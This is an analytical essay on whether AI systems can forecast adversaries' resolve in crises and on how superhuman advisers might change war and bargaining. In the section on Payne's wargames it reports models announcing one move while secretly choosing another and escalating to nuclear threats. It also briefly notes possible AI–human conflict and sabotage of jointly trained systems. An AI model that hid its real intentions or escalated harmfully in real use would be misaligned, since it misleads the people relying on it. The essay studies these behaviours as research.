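Forecasts also depend on how much people have written about a country. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested whether Llama, a model from Meta, could predict escalating violence in places including Myanmar, South Sudan and Yemen. In 210 cases from seven countries with little coverage, the model predicted escalation every time and was right in about a quarter of them. This shows that a model can sound informed about a conflict while failing to distinguish months when violence will escalate from months when it won't. Llama is not among the strongest current systems, though, and those may not fail in the same way.

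### A war that the models had not read about

A model tested on a past war may have read about the outcome during its training. In March 2026, researchers mostly avoided this problem by testing models on the war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments early in the war and asked 42 questions with checkable answers, giving the models only the information that was public at each moment.

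The models' analyses often addressed the incentives behind leaders' statements, not just the statements themselves. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics among several actors with unclear aims. Early in the war, the models predicted that the other powers would contain the fighting quickly, but later they described a longer war of attrition.

Human outsiders have also usually found forces and supplies easier to judge than intentions. The models expected a short war early on, and they may have underestimated how much loss the two sides would tolerate, though a war can last for other reasons. Forty-two questions about one conflict are too few to measure how much worse the models are at judging politics. But the study is closer to an analyst's work than most forecasting tournaments are, because the models had to follow one crisis as it developed.

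### Forecasts that begin with "if"

To choose its demand, A needs to know how B would respond to each demand it might make. Forecasters call such estimates conditional forecasts.

AI systems seem to be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap when it tested this about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess how it compared with an ordinary intelligent person. They are preparing a new test.

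A conditional forecast can also be correct and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose governments have made 100 large demands, 80 on reluctant rivals, who accept 90% of the time, and 20 on resolved rivals, who accept 20% of the time. Rivals have then accepted 76 of the 100. But if A makes a large demand on a rival that is equally likely to be reluctant or resolved, the chance of acceptance is only 55%. A system that learned from the record alone would overestimate this chance, because governments had mostly chosen to press opponents who looked ready to give in.

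The system can correct for this if it has data on what made those opponents look weak, and an AI can take far more such factors into account than a person can. The correction is hard to check because nobody can rerun a real crisis with a different demand. Alexander describes how the institute's researchers address this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer game about rival civilisations, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. He admits that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but the game may still show how much less accurate an AI system is on questions about cause and effect than on ordinary questions.

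### Imitating a leader

Another approach is to build an imitation of the leader and ask it questions. *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (The Star, January 2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes a tool that lets American intelligence analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers. The CIA had developed it over the previous two years. Its analysts already used secret and public information to write profiles that predict how leaders will behave, and the chatbot helps with this work.

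The report gives no figure for the tool's accuracy. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised it as an example of software that the agency had put into use quickly and cheaply, which doesn't show that its predictions were accurate. The agency may have tested it in secret, but a leader makes few big decisions, so a careful test would take a long time. Ten predictions would not be enough, because a tool that was right only 60% of the time in the long run would still get at least eight of them right about one time in six.

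Even a perfect imitation of a leader could give a wrong prediction if an analyst only asked it what it would do. In the spring of 1950, such a copy of President Truman might have said sincerely that he would stay out if North Korea invaded the South, but Truman chose to fight when the invasion came that June. An analyst would have done better to simulate the invasion for the copy, including the telegrams and the advisers' arguments, and see what it chose.

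Crisis simulations come closer to this. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe 2026) describes the game, which opens with a Russian drilling platform and its naval escort anchoring in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The players had five turns, covering about a day, to decide how to respond.

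The attachés and outside experts on Russia found much of the AI's behaviour realistic. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the United Nations, cut off exports of Arctic oil and released staged film of the boarding. These moves split the NATO players over whether to press on. The AI kept up this sort of pressure throughout without starting a war.

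The AI was also too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or an emotional or disproportionate move, and it never sent the kind of personal message between heads of state that Russia has used in real crises. One expert said Russia often escalates as if playing chicken, which the AI hardly did. It raised pressure in steady steps, sometimes seemingly regardless of what NATO had done.

The researchers had caused some of this. Their instructions penalised escalation and gave Vladimir Putin's government the greatest weight, but did not describe Putin's own attitude to risk. Wolfe thinks a detailed profile of the leader would help, which seems plausible, but the people who wrote it would have to supply much of what an analyst wants to learn from the model. The French analysts who thought an invasion of Ukraine would be too damaging to Russia had also imagined a more cautious Putin than the real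 one. The experts could judge only whether the AI's moves seemed Russian, because no real Russian government faced the same crisis.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with graduate students who had played governments and other organisations in four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models then received the same briefings and lists of possible actions. Each model chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the opening round, and between 16% and 33% of the time in the next.

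Each list had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time, and the later results are hardly better than that. Agreement may have fallen partly because the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement, had only one round and so was absent from the later results. Two groups of students might have disagreed with each other too, so low agreement does not prove that the models behaved unlike humans in general. The models' explanations were usually about stability and cooperation and contained little about outwitting an opponent, which would be a serious fault in an imitation of an aggressive leader.

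Models do better at predicting how people respond on average. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), Zhu, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants in earlier foreign policy experiments. One tested whether people take more risks when they hear about lives lost instead of lives saved. Another tested whether they think less of a proposal if it comes from an adversary. The simulated responses matched the real results in all three experiments on individuals and pointed in the same direction as the real ones in five of six comparisons between groups, though the model could misjudge the size of an effect. Such simulations could help an analyst predict how the public might react to an ultimatum, but they are much weaker evidence about a particular leader, who may have reached power because he is unlike most people.

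### Reading an opponent during a crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most direct test of whether an AI system can judge an opponent's resolve. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in invented crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

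On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these actions, but Payne assigned each a number to measure forecast errors. Major conventional operations counted as 80, nuclear signalling began at 125, the use of smaller nuclear weapons began at 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000.

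The table shows each model's average forecasting error in games without a deadline, along with its results against the other models.

| Model | Average error without a deadline | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

An error of 85 is larger than the distance between a conventional offensive and a nuclear alert, though these errors look small on a scale that reaches 1,000 and Payne calls the forecasts generally accurate. If one side seldom changed course in a long game, a forecaster might also do quite well by assuming that it would repeat its last move.

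The models were better at describing each other than at using what they had noticed. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its mildest moves, but went further than announced in 70% of those in the middle of the scale. Its opponents had a record of this and still failed to adapt. GPT-5.2, which tended to expect too little aggression, attributed this pattern to poor self-control, though Payne considers it a deliberate strategy.

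The largest surprises came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without one, and its rivals took advantage. When there was a deadline, it behaved the same way until near the end, then escalated sharply. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude wrote that this suggested its rival's resolve "may be cracking" and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a full nuclear strike and won.

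Gemini made a similar mistake in another game. On the last turn, it forecast a purely conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of acting less aggressively than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign. In a third game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but it hardly adjusted its forecast for that possibility.

Claude and Gemini treated GPT-5.2's restraint as strong evidence of weak resolve, when GPT-5.2 may have held back only because it still had time. The error would make sense if they expected a resolved player to escalate early. Suppose a rival starts with a 50% chance that GPT-5.2 is resolved, and an unresolved player would never have escalated by now. If a resolved player would have done so 80% of the time, continued restraint lowers the chance that GPT-5.2 is resolved to about 17%. But if a resolved player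 usually waits for the deadline and would have escalated by now only 10% of the time, the chance is still 47%.

The evidence for this is weaker than the vivid examples suggest. Only 12 games had a deadline, and Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario. An accident rule also sometimes replaced a model's move with a more extreme one. This rule produced two of the three all-out nuclear outcomes, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move. In one of these games, Gemini had forecast a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, so the forecast may have been much closer to GPT-5.2's choice than to the outcome.

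More importantly, the models in Payne's games were predicting other models. None of them chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing, so a forecaster who always predicted no concessions would have been right on every turn. Human governments sometimes give way, and knowing when they will is the main reason to estimate their resolve. The games therefore cannot show whether an AI system could predict when a real leader would prefer to settle.

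OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released stronger models, so these error rates do not measure what AI can do now. A newer model might account for how a deadline changes what restraint means. It would still need evidence of how the particular leader behaves under a deadline, and he may never have faced a similar one.

### Whether governments should use such predictions

Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear strategy is mostly about anticipating an adversary's response, and that if AI can do this better than humans, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Peters wants people to make the decision and treat the AI's answer as one input among several.

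He gives an invented example in which the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan Island with conventional weapons. The model predicts a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii.

The tournament results are the best support for Peters. If AI systems can match professional forecasters on public questions at much lower cost, a government that ignored the systems' forecasts would be giving up useful information. But his example is a conditional forecast about an event without precedent, and AI systems have done worse on conditional questions. The forecast would also be almost impossible to check. Suppose another model put the chance of a strike on Guam at 2% instead of 10%. Even if the United States could carry out 20 such attacks, the chance of seeing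 no strike on Guam would be 12% if the first model was right and 67% if the second was.

Peters would also give the model profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed objectives and an estimate of how much each side has at stake. These inputs cover most of what makes up resolve. If analysts underestimated how much China's leaders cared about the base, the model would probably underestimate the danger too, while still giving an exact percentage.

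Syed Ali Abbas, a researcher at the Islamabad strategic studies centre CISS, worries about this kind of precision. He argues that deterrence depends on how people perceive risk and resolve, and that these perceptions "cannot be reduced to data or probabilities". A state may be able to calculate the damage from its strike, but the opponent's response depends on pressures and beliefs that the strike will change. If AI makes leaders more confident without making their opponents more predictable, they may take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

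Some of the experiments Abbas cites test what models recommend, so they provide little evidence about whether models can predict an adversary. In one, models considered 640 possible military interventions, and the chance of victory and support at home influenced their advice about twice as much as casualties or economic costs did. That is a reason to be careful about asking a model whether to fight.

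Payne's games are better evidence for Abbas's worry, since Claude and Gemini each saw signs of danger but still predicted too little of it. The NATO game also supports his case, because the AI's portrayal of Russia was coherent and persuasive but lacked the volatility that experts expected. But Abbas goes too far in saying that resolve cannot be reduced to probabilities. Anyone can estimate the probability that a leader will back down, and comparing many such estimates with what happened shows how accurate they are.

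A government could begin by testing its AI system on events that happen often. Before each new sanction, naval patrol or diplomatic protest, it could record how the system and human analysts each predict the rival will respond. After a few hundred cases, it would know which was more accurate and whether either was overconfident. Poor predictions would be a good reason not to use the system to predict the response to an attack on Hainan, though accurate ones would not prove that it could do so.

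## What would change if both rivals had superhuman advisers

If one government can use an AI system to study its rival, the rival can do the same. In online debates about AI, some people have claimed that sufficiently rational agents would never fight each other. They argue that war wastes resources and happens only when the two sides disagree about who would win. On this view, two superhuman advisers would agree on the likely outcome, so their governments could divide the prize accordingly without fighting.

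Others replied that Fearon's two main causes of war, private information and commitment problems, would remain however rational the advisers were. The original claim also leaves out resolve. In the ultimatum game with hidden costs of war, both states knew the exact probability of victory, p, and still fought more than a third of the time.

One suggestion in these debates was to replace the war with a simulation of it and promise beforehand to accept the result. This could work even if the advisers disagreed. Suppose A's adviser puts A's chance of winning at 0.7, B's adviser puts it at 0.4, and war would cost each side 0.1 of the prize's value. A would then value war at 0.6 and B at 0.5, so no division of the prize would look better than war to both. But both would prefer a simulation whose winner took the whole prize, which A would value at 0.7 and B at 0.6.

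A realistic simulation of the war would need both sides' secret plans, and the side that lost the simulation might fight anyway. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning a war against B, and the two sides instead roll a ten-sided die that gives A the same odds. If A attacks whenever it loses the roll, B loses the prize 99% of the time instead of 90%.

### When two estimates must agree

The best formal reason to expect two advisers to converge is a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976). If two people start with the same beliefs, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence.

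Common knowledge requires more than both people knowing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all arrive for class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Once somebody says it aloud, they all know, they all know that they all know, and so on without end.

In Aumann's example, two people each privately toss the same coin once. The coin may be biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds and the second puts it at one-third. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both change their estimate to one-half. If each had made several tosses and neither knew how many the other had made, one exchange might not be enough,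 but they would eventually agree if they kept exchanging revised estimates.

Knowing each other's estimates is not enough to make the two sides agree. Suppose a neutral fleet is equally likely to be in the north, east, south or west port, and A would win a war only if the fleet is in the north or west. The fleet is actually in the north. A's adviser knows that it is in the north or east, so it puts p, A's chance of winning, at one-half. B's adviser knows only that the fleet is not in the west, so it puts p at one-third. Each adviser can work out the other's estimate, but they still disagree.

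The estimates are not common knowledge, because B's adviser thinks the fleet might be in the south. If it were there, A's adviser would be unable to rule out the west and would not know B's estimate. If B's adviser announces its estimate of one-third, everyone can rule out the west. If A's adviser then repeats its estimate of one-half, B's adviser can rule out the south, because A's adviser would have lowered its estimate to zero if the fleet were there. Both advisers now put p at one-half. Their shared estimate is inaccurate, since A would in fact have won for certain, but an even division would still keep the peace.

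The people in Aumann's example trust each other, but rivals usually have no reason to. If heads favoured A in the coin example, B would claim to have seen tails whatever it saw, and A would ignore the claim. The theorem therefore describes the result of an honest exchange but does not show that rivals would have one. Rivals can sometimes learn from each other's actions instead. In the dice game of Fey and Ramsay, a player's willingness to bet reveals that he has a good number, but this prevents a war only if war requires both sides to be willing.

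The assumption of shared starting beliefs may suit AI advisers better than generals, since developers train many systems on much the same public text. Aumann admitted that his theorem could count against this assumption for people, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. He thought they might also suspect each other of biased reasoning. Two copies of the same AI system would have less reason to suspect this, but they might share a mistake. A shared mistake about p would do little harm to peace until one government discovered it.

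### Why public knowledge does not explain wars

Suppose both advisers have read everything public and drawn the right conclusions. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that the terms states offer each other already reflect whatever they can see. As in the ultimatum game, visible strength changes A's demand, and only what A cannot see can lead to war.

Gartzke compares this to a poker game in which each player is dealt the same hand every round. The players would soon learn who held what, and nobody with a losing hand would bet. He also compares a government to an archer who corrects for everything she has learned to expect, and so misses only because of something peculiar to that shot. Camouflage matters for the same reason, since a reluctant state that bluffs successfully looks like a resolved one to outsiders as well as to its rival.

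In Gartzke's example, two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning, and war would cost A $20. B's cost is secret and could be anything from zero to some limit. Gartzke has A make a demand that B would barely accept if its cost were average, so half of the possible types of B fight. He concludes that the best predictions of which crises become wars would be right about as often as a coin toss.

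This goes too far, because A's best demand also depends on what A would lose by fighting. If B's cost could be anything up to $40, A would do better to demand $60 than the $70 that Gartzke's rule implies, and war would follow only a quarter of the time. Someone who always predicted peace would be right in 75% of crises but still could not say which crises would end in war, so Gartzke's main point holds.

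If he is right, better public analysis would make war rarer without making the remaining wars easier to predict. Even imperfect analysis could prevent some wars. In the running example of hidden costs, the chance of war was 37.5% when B's cost could range from 0 to 0.4. If A's adviser could narrow that range to 0.05–0.35, the chance would fall to 25%. If it could narrow the range to 0.1–0.3, A would do best to demand 0.7, which B would accept whatever its cost within that range.

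### Settling at the agreed odds

The two governments might not need to know anything about each other's resolve to keep the peace. If both advisers estimate p at 0.6, and both governments know this, the governments can avoid war by dividing the prize 0.6 to 0.4, as the arbitrator did when costs were hidden. This is the most hopeful possibility for superhuman advisers, because p is usually easier than resolve to estimate from outside.

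If war is costly, the two estimates need not match for the rivals to reach a settlement. Suppose A's adviser estimates p at 0.63, B's estimates it at 0.57, and war would cost each side at least 0.05. A then needs a share of no more than 0.58, and B will concede at least 0.62, so both would accept any division that gives A between 0.58 and 0.62.

But a resolved state may refuse such a division because it expects to do better in a crisis. The table compares the two for Fey and Ramsay's small crisis game, in which p was also 0.6.

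| State | Expected payoff from the crisis | Share at the agreed odds |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved A | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Reluctant A | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Resolved B | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Reluctant B | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Both reluctant types would welcome a settlement at the agreed odds, but both resolved types would be worse off under it. A good adviser would warn its government that if only reluctant states accept, accepting reveals that a state is reluctant, and its rival may then ask for more. This could deter reluctant states from accepting too.

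The advisers may also agree on a p that one government knows to be wrong. In the endurance example, both advisers would use public data to put A's chance of winning at one-half. But if B's leaders knew they would hold out for 14 months, they would expect to win and would refuse an even division. Secret weapons cause the same difficulty. If public data showed only that p was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the total costs of war were 0.1, the advisers would have to halve that range before any procedure could guarantee peace.

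Even if there were no secrets left, the two sides might still have a commitment problem. Better forecasts can make such a problem worse.

### How better information can cause a war

Suppose p, A's chance of winning a war, is 0.6 today and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 to A. A tenth of the prize's value comes this year and the rest later. If A expects p to stay at 0.6, an even-handed division gives it 0.6, so it has no reason to fight.

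Now A's adviser discovers that B is developing a weapon that will reduce p to 0.2 next year. B would then let A have at most 0.3 of what remained. Even if A took everything this year, peace would be worth only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 to it. A therefore attacks now, because it could not rely on B's promise to be generous later.

OscarD (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, fears that war could break out if one country is about to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. OscarD thinks a country that developed it alone would probably become so powerful that nobody could hold it to earlier agreements. Its rivals might then prefer to fight while they still could. OscarD favours more transparency about AI capabilities but recognises that a government that learned how far its rival had got could become more alarmed and more willing to attack.

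Good but imperfect information can also cause a war when there is no commitment problem. In the example with two types of B, p was 0.3 if B was strong and 0.7 if it was weak. A made the safe demand of 0.35 if it thought B had at least a 0.8 chance of being strong. Suppose 85 of every 100 possible Bs are strong. Without an adviser, A makes the safe demand and there is never a war.

If A now has an adviser that identifies both types correctly 80% of the time, it will classify 29 of the 100 Bs as weak, but 17 of those will be strong. A does best to demand 0.75 from any B classified as weak, and the strong ones fight, which raises the chance of war from zero to 17%. The advice still raises A's average payoff from 0.35 to 0.381. A perfect adviser would remove the risk again, so the danger comes from advice that is accurate enough for A to act on but still sometimes wrong.

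### Knowing one's own stakes

An adviser could also help its government work out how much it values the prize. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a confrontation in which two sides keep escalating until one concedes or a disaster that neither controls occurs. The side that concedes keeps a payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 plus the value it places on winning. If disaster comes first, both get nothing. Neither side can observe how much the other values winning, and each may be unsure how much it values winning itself.

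When the two sides start out alike, knowing their own stakes more accurately makes them more likely to avoid disaster. The table shows the chance of peace when the stakes are equally likely to take any value within a range.

| Possible value of winning | Neither side knows its own stakes | Both sides know their own stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| 0 to 2 | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| 0 to 10 | 28.6% | 53.3% |

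A side that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner, and one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. On average, each side still plans to run as much risk as before, but the confrontation ends as soon as either side concedes, so better knowledge of the stakes tends to shorten it. Larger stakes have the opposite effect. In one of Sorokin and Winter's examples, the average value of winning rises from one-half to two-thirds, and both sides end up worse off because they escalate further.

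If the two sides start out alike and only one learns slightly more about its stakes, peace becomes more likely, but by half as much as if both sides did. If they start out different, even a small improvement for one side can make peace less likely. Suppose that winning is worth between 0 and 1 to each side, A knows exactly what winning is worth to it, and B knows little more than the average. The chance of peace is then above 99.99%, because B concedes very early against most types of A. If B also learned exactly what winning is worth to it, the chance would fall to 87.3%.

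That near-certainty depends partly on Sorokin and Winter's assumption that each side has a tiny chance of never conceding, which they use to choose among the model's several equilibria. Their model also has no offers or compromises, and they make no claim about cases where one side's secret affects the other's payoff from winning.

The result gives a government good reason to find out what it wants before a crisis. It is harder to apply to advisers that work from public data. If A's adviser can calculate what a strait is worth to A from trade figures and maps, B's adviser can too. Each side would then learn about the other as well as itself, which the model rules out.

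### Public knowledge in a technology race

Information about power can also be dangerous when states are competing to build something rather than bargaining over a prize. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to introduce a powerful new military technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. Each state must choose between making its technology safer and improving its chance of winning.

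If capabilities become public, states that find they are far apart compete less. States that find they are close have a reason to cut corners on safety. The overall effect depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. In an earlier model, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the slightest lead guaranteed victory, and found that public knowledge could make the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in highly decisive races. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, and public knowledge usually reduces the danger.

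The disaster in this model comes from the technology itself, so the model does not show whether public knowledge of the rivals' capabilities would make an attack more likely. It does show that the same disclosure could calm one pair of rivals and alarm another. Two governments considering whether to publish their capabilities may not know beforehand which effect it would have on them.

Military power may also become harder to judge as armies rely more on AI. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that a conflict between AI systems and people would be prone to information failures, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret. Both problems would also arise between two states with AI-run forces. As OscarD points out, a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show which algorithms are running inside it. Spies with access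 to the right laboratory might find out more.

### When rivals know that someone is analysing their data

Governments may manipulate evidence once they know how their rivals use it. OscarD repeats a story that the Soviet Union flew the same fighter planes over a military parade more than once to make foreigners think it had more of them. A modern government could mislead its rivals in a similar way with shipping records, budget figures or leaked memos.

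A reluctant B will fake resolve only if it gains more than it loses by doing so. Suppose A would again demand 0.7 from a B that looks resolved and 0.9 from one that looks reluctant. A reluctant B then gains 0.2 by looking resolved. If it can do this by planting a few angry memos and loses only 0.01 in the process, it will, so A's adviser should ignore such memos. If it would have to call up reserves and close factories to be convincing, and would lose 0.3 by doing so, it will not try.

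An AI adviser could make deception harder by checking many sources against each other. To fake a tank regiment, for example, B would also need matching evidence of fuel, barracks and soldiers who are away from home. But B's own adviser could help it plan a consistent deception, so detection might not improve faster than deception. Evidence of resolve seems easier to fake than evidence of power, because much of it consists of statements that a government can produce in any quantity.

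Some states will want to look weaker than they are, as China did in Korea in 1950. This might still mislead an adviser that had learned to discount boasts. Publishing a list of the signs an adviser relied on would soon make those signs less reliable, because states would change their behavior in response.

### Inspection and conditional disclosure

If public data are not enough, the two sides could show each other what they are hiding. Lindsey describes how, during the siege of Fort Niagara in 1759, the British let the French commander meet officers from a relief force they had defeated, so he could check for himself how the balance of power had changed. The British gave up no advantage by revealing the defeat, because they had already won the battle.

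If states can prove their strength without sacrificing anything, even those that would prefer secrecy may have to reveal theirs. If state A does not know how strong its rival B is, and B has the strongest army A thinks possible, B will show that army to get better terms. A can then infer that B is weaker than that if it stays silent, so B has a reason to show its army even if it is only the next strongest possible. Eventually A treats silence as a sign of weakness. The same reasoning would apply to resolve if a state could prove it.

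This can fail if a side harms itself by proving its strength. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which B cannot show its strength without also showing where it is vulnerable. Suppose that B is strong, so that p is 0.3, and each side would lose 0.05 by going to war. B can expect 0.65 from fighting. It has a weak point in one of two places. If A raided the weak point, A would gain 0.05 and B would lose 0.1. If A raided the other place, A would lose 0.1, so A will not raid without knowing where the weak point is.

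If B lets inspectors in, A learns that B is strong and offers it 0.65 to keep the peace. But A also learns where B's weak point is and raids it, which leaves B with 0.55. B therefore keeps the inspectors out and fights.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making the disclosure conditional. Each side submits a computer program that can read the other's program before deciding what to reveal. B's program could be written to open B's records only if A's program was bound not to raid and to offer B at least 0.70. By offering 0.70, A would keep 0.30, more than the 0.25 it expects from fighting a strong B. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could get if the other side set out to punish it. Some of these outcomes waste nothing.

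Rivals could reveal their military power without weakening it if they bargained through programs that could read each other and disclose secrets only to a program committed not to exploit them. The programs could reveal resolve only if they also made the decision to fight. If a leader could overrule his program, its contents would be weak evidence of how much loss he would accept. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem about such programs also assumes that neither side can submit false information and that both are bound by their programs' commitments. These assumptions remove most of what makes bargaining between states difficult. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems have no such abilities.

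### Lie detection

OscarD suggests that if AI led to much better lie detection, leaders could show that they meant to keep the treaties they signed. A could also use it to learn B's resolve, by asking B's leader whether he would fight over a demand of 0.75. Answering would usually not weaken B on the battlefield. If A asked B's generals about their plan of attack, their answers would reveal B's power, but the plan might then be useless.

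A truthful answer shows only what a leader intends at the time, so President Truman could have passed a test of truthfulness shortly before he changed his mind about Korea. A treaty has the same weakness, because a leader can sign it intending to keep it, then change his mind or lose office a year later. A government could also get around the test by sending an envoy who did not know what his leader had decided.

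Most types of B would also dislike the test, because they get worse terms once A knows their cost of war. Reluctant leaders would therefore look for reasons to refuse, such as dignity or national security. If some resolved leaders refused for the same reasons, A could not treat a refusal as proof of reluctance.

### Joint custody of AI systems

Some writers on AI propose that rivals examine the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of each other's AI systems, or place the weights in joint custody. Rivals could also train a new system together and give it the means to enforce an agreement. This is the most ambitious proposal because it is meant to solve commitment problems as well as information problems.

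Inspecting the weights of a state's AI could reveal part of its power, particularly if the AI ran its weapons or its research. But inspection could also erase the state's advantage, since a rival that copied the weights would have the same system. Joint custody might prevent copying, though each side would have to trust the safeguards. The weights would reveal resolve only to the extent that the AI, rather than the leader, decided when to stop fighting.

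Nobody can yet reliably predict a model's future behaviour from its weights. One side might also sabotage a jointly trained system without the other noticing, and any tool for detecting sabotage would need checking too. Supporters reply that the checks only have to be good enough to make an agreement better than the alternative. That is a fair point when the alternative is a ruinous war, but less so when one side expects to win easily. A mistake would also be unusually hard to correct once the shared system controlled the weapons.

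### When to agree on inspections

How much a state would lose by agreeing to verification depends on when it agrees. In Reed's example of hidden strength with total war costs of 0.1, B's average payoff is 0.4625 if A makes its best ultimatum without knowing p, and 0.45 if A knows p exactly. If B did not yet know how strong it would be, it would therefore lose only 0.0125 on average by agreeing to future inspections. In the example of hidden costs, it would lose about 0.078 by agreeing to let A verify its resolve, roughly six times as much. In both cases A would gain more than B lost, so it could compensate B. But once B knows that its army is weak, it could lose up to 0.1 from an inspection, and a small payment might no longer persuade it.
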